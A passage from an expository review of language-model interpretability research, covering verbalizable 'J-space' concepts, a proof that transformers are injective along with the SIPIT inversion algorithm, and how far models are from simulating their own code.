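Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed a method for finding the concepts that a model is ready to mention. For each layer *l*, they calculated how small changes in the activations *h*ₗ affect the activations of the final layer, *h*, for the current token and later ones. They averaged the effects over a thousand prompts:

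*J*ₗ = average of ∂*h*/∂*h*ₗ

Multiplying a layer's activations by *J*ₗ and converting the result into scores for words gives a list of words those activations tend to make the model say. The averaging separates a general tendency to mention a concept from its effect in one sentence. While Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the list included "halfway" and "done", although neither word was in the request or the answer.

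Only a few such concepts are strongly active at once. The researchers call this set the J-space, and most of the model's features lie outside it. When they suppressed the J-space, the model could still write fluently but had trouble with complex reasoning. According to Anthropic, the model also doesn't need the J-space to recall simple facts or use correct grammar. A model may therefore be able to report that it is halfway through a task, but not how it chose a verb ending.

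This supports part of the trade-off argument, since the model cannot report most of its processing. But the model also uses the concepts it can report for some of its hardest work, so making a concept reportable need not take capacity away from the task. The researchers also trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted it, and removing the new concepts from its activations largely reversed the improvement.

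The method is approximate and mainly finds concepts that a single token can name. A small J-space in one model also doesn't show that the reportable share shrinks as models become more capable.

### Information that is present but out of reach

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that a standard transformer almost certainly gives each input a different internal state. This seems to contradict premise 3, that an abstraction maps many originals to one summary.

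Take two different texts, *s* and *s*′, and let *r*(*s*; *θ*) be the activations for the last token of *s* when the model has weights *θ*. The squared distance between the two states is

*D*(*θ*) = ‖*r*(*s*; *θ*) − *r*(*s*′; *θ*)‖²

The parts of the network are smooth enough to make *D* an analytic function of the weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a zero-volume set of weights. The researchers rule out the first case by constructing weights for which *D* is not zero. Random starting weights therefore have zero probability of falling in the zero-volume set, and the researchers prove that ordinary training doesn't move them into it. The same holds for every pair of texts up to a fixed length.

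They also compared about 5 billion pairs of texts in each of several models and found no pair in which both texts produced the same state. Their algorithm, SIPIT, recovered texts of 20 tokens perfectly from the activations of GPT-2 Small, in 28 seconds on average. It tries possible first tokens until the resulting activations match, then moves on to the second token.

The theorem assumes weights and activations with unlimited precision. A real machine stores its state in a fixed number of bits, so it can represent only a limited number of texts distinctly. Suppose the last state consists of 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits. A token from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes about 17 bits, so texts longer than about 3,900 tokens can't all have different states. The theorem also covers only the text a model is reading. It doesn't show that different training histories lead to different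 weights, or that anyone could recover the reasons for a model's design.

Even when the information is present, the model may be unable to use it. SIPIT reruns the model for many candidate tokens and needs the activations at every position in the text. Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery from only the last state to future work. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) uses a more practical standard, counting a model as invertible only if someone can find a way to invert it.

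In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, models didn't report injected states, even though a separate classifier could use their activations at the point of the report to identify which condition the researchers had applied. An outside observer with the right tool can therefore know something about a model that the model can't state.

### How far are models from the introspection threshold?

Zhang and colleagues define introspection as a program's ability to simulate its own code, a much stricter definition than the one used in the injection experiments. Let *f*(*x*) simulate program *x* for a limited number of steps, let *V* evaluate the simulation, and let *M* rewrite the code. By the recursion theorem, some program *w* behaves exactly like *M*(*V*(*f*(*w*))), and *w* is the self-improving unit their conjecture requires.

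They reviewed published research to see how closely language models approach this standard.

| Ability | Their assessment of current models |
|---|---|
| Building a model of oneself | Partial |
| Simulating oneself to predict one's behaviour | Weak |
| Detecting one's own errors | Unreliable |
| Using this knowledge to improve oneself | Shallow, with gains that soon level off |

They call the result "quasi-introspection". The evidence on prediction is especially mixed. In one study they cite, a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on examples of that behaviour. In another, which covered 21 models, researchers found no sign that models had special access to their own grammatical judgements.

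Zhang and colleagues identify lack of access to the weights as the main obstacle. There is no established evidence that deployed models can read or control their own weights, which are far too large to fit in their context. A model can reason in several steps by writing text and reading it back, but this lets it work only on the text, not on the weights that produced it. Zhang and colleagues present this as a judgement about current architectures, not a consequence of the recursion theorem.

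They also don't require a model to contain a copy of every weight, only an adequate description of what the weights do. If such a description could stay short as networks grew, larger networks would not necessarily be further from the threshold. Gao and colleagues raise the less hopeful possibility that capable models perform complex tasks in ways no simple description can capture. In that case, an adequate self-description would have to grow more complex as the model became more capable.
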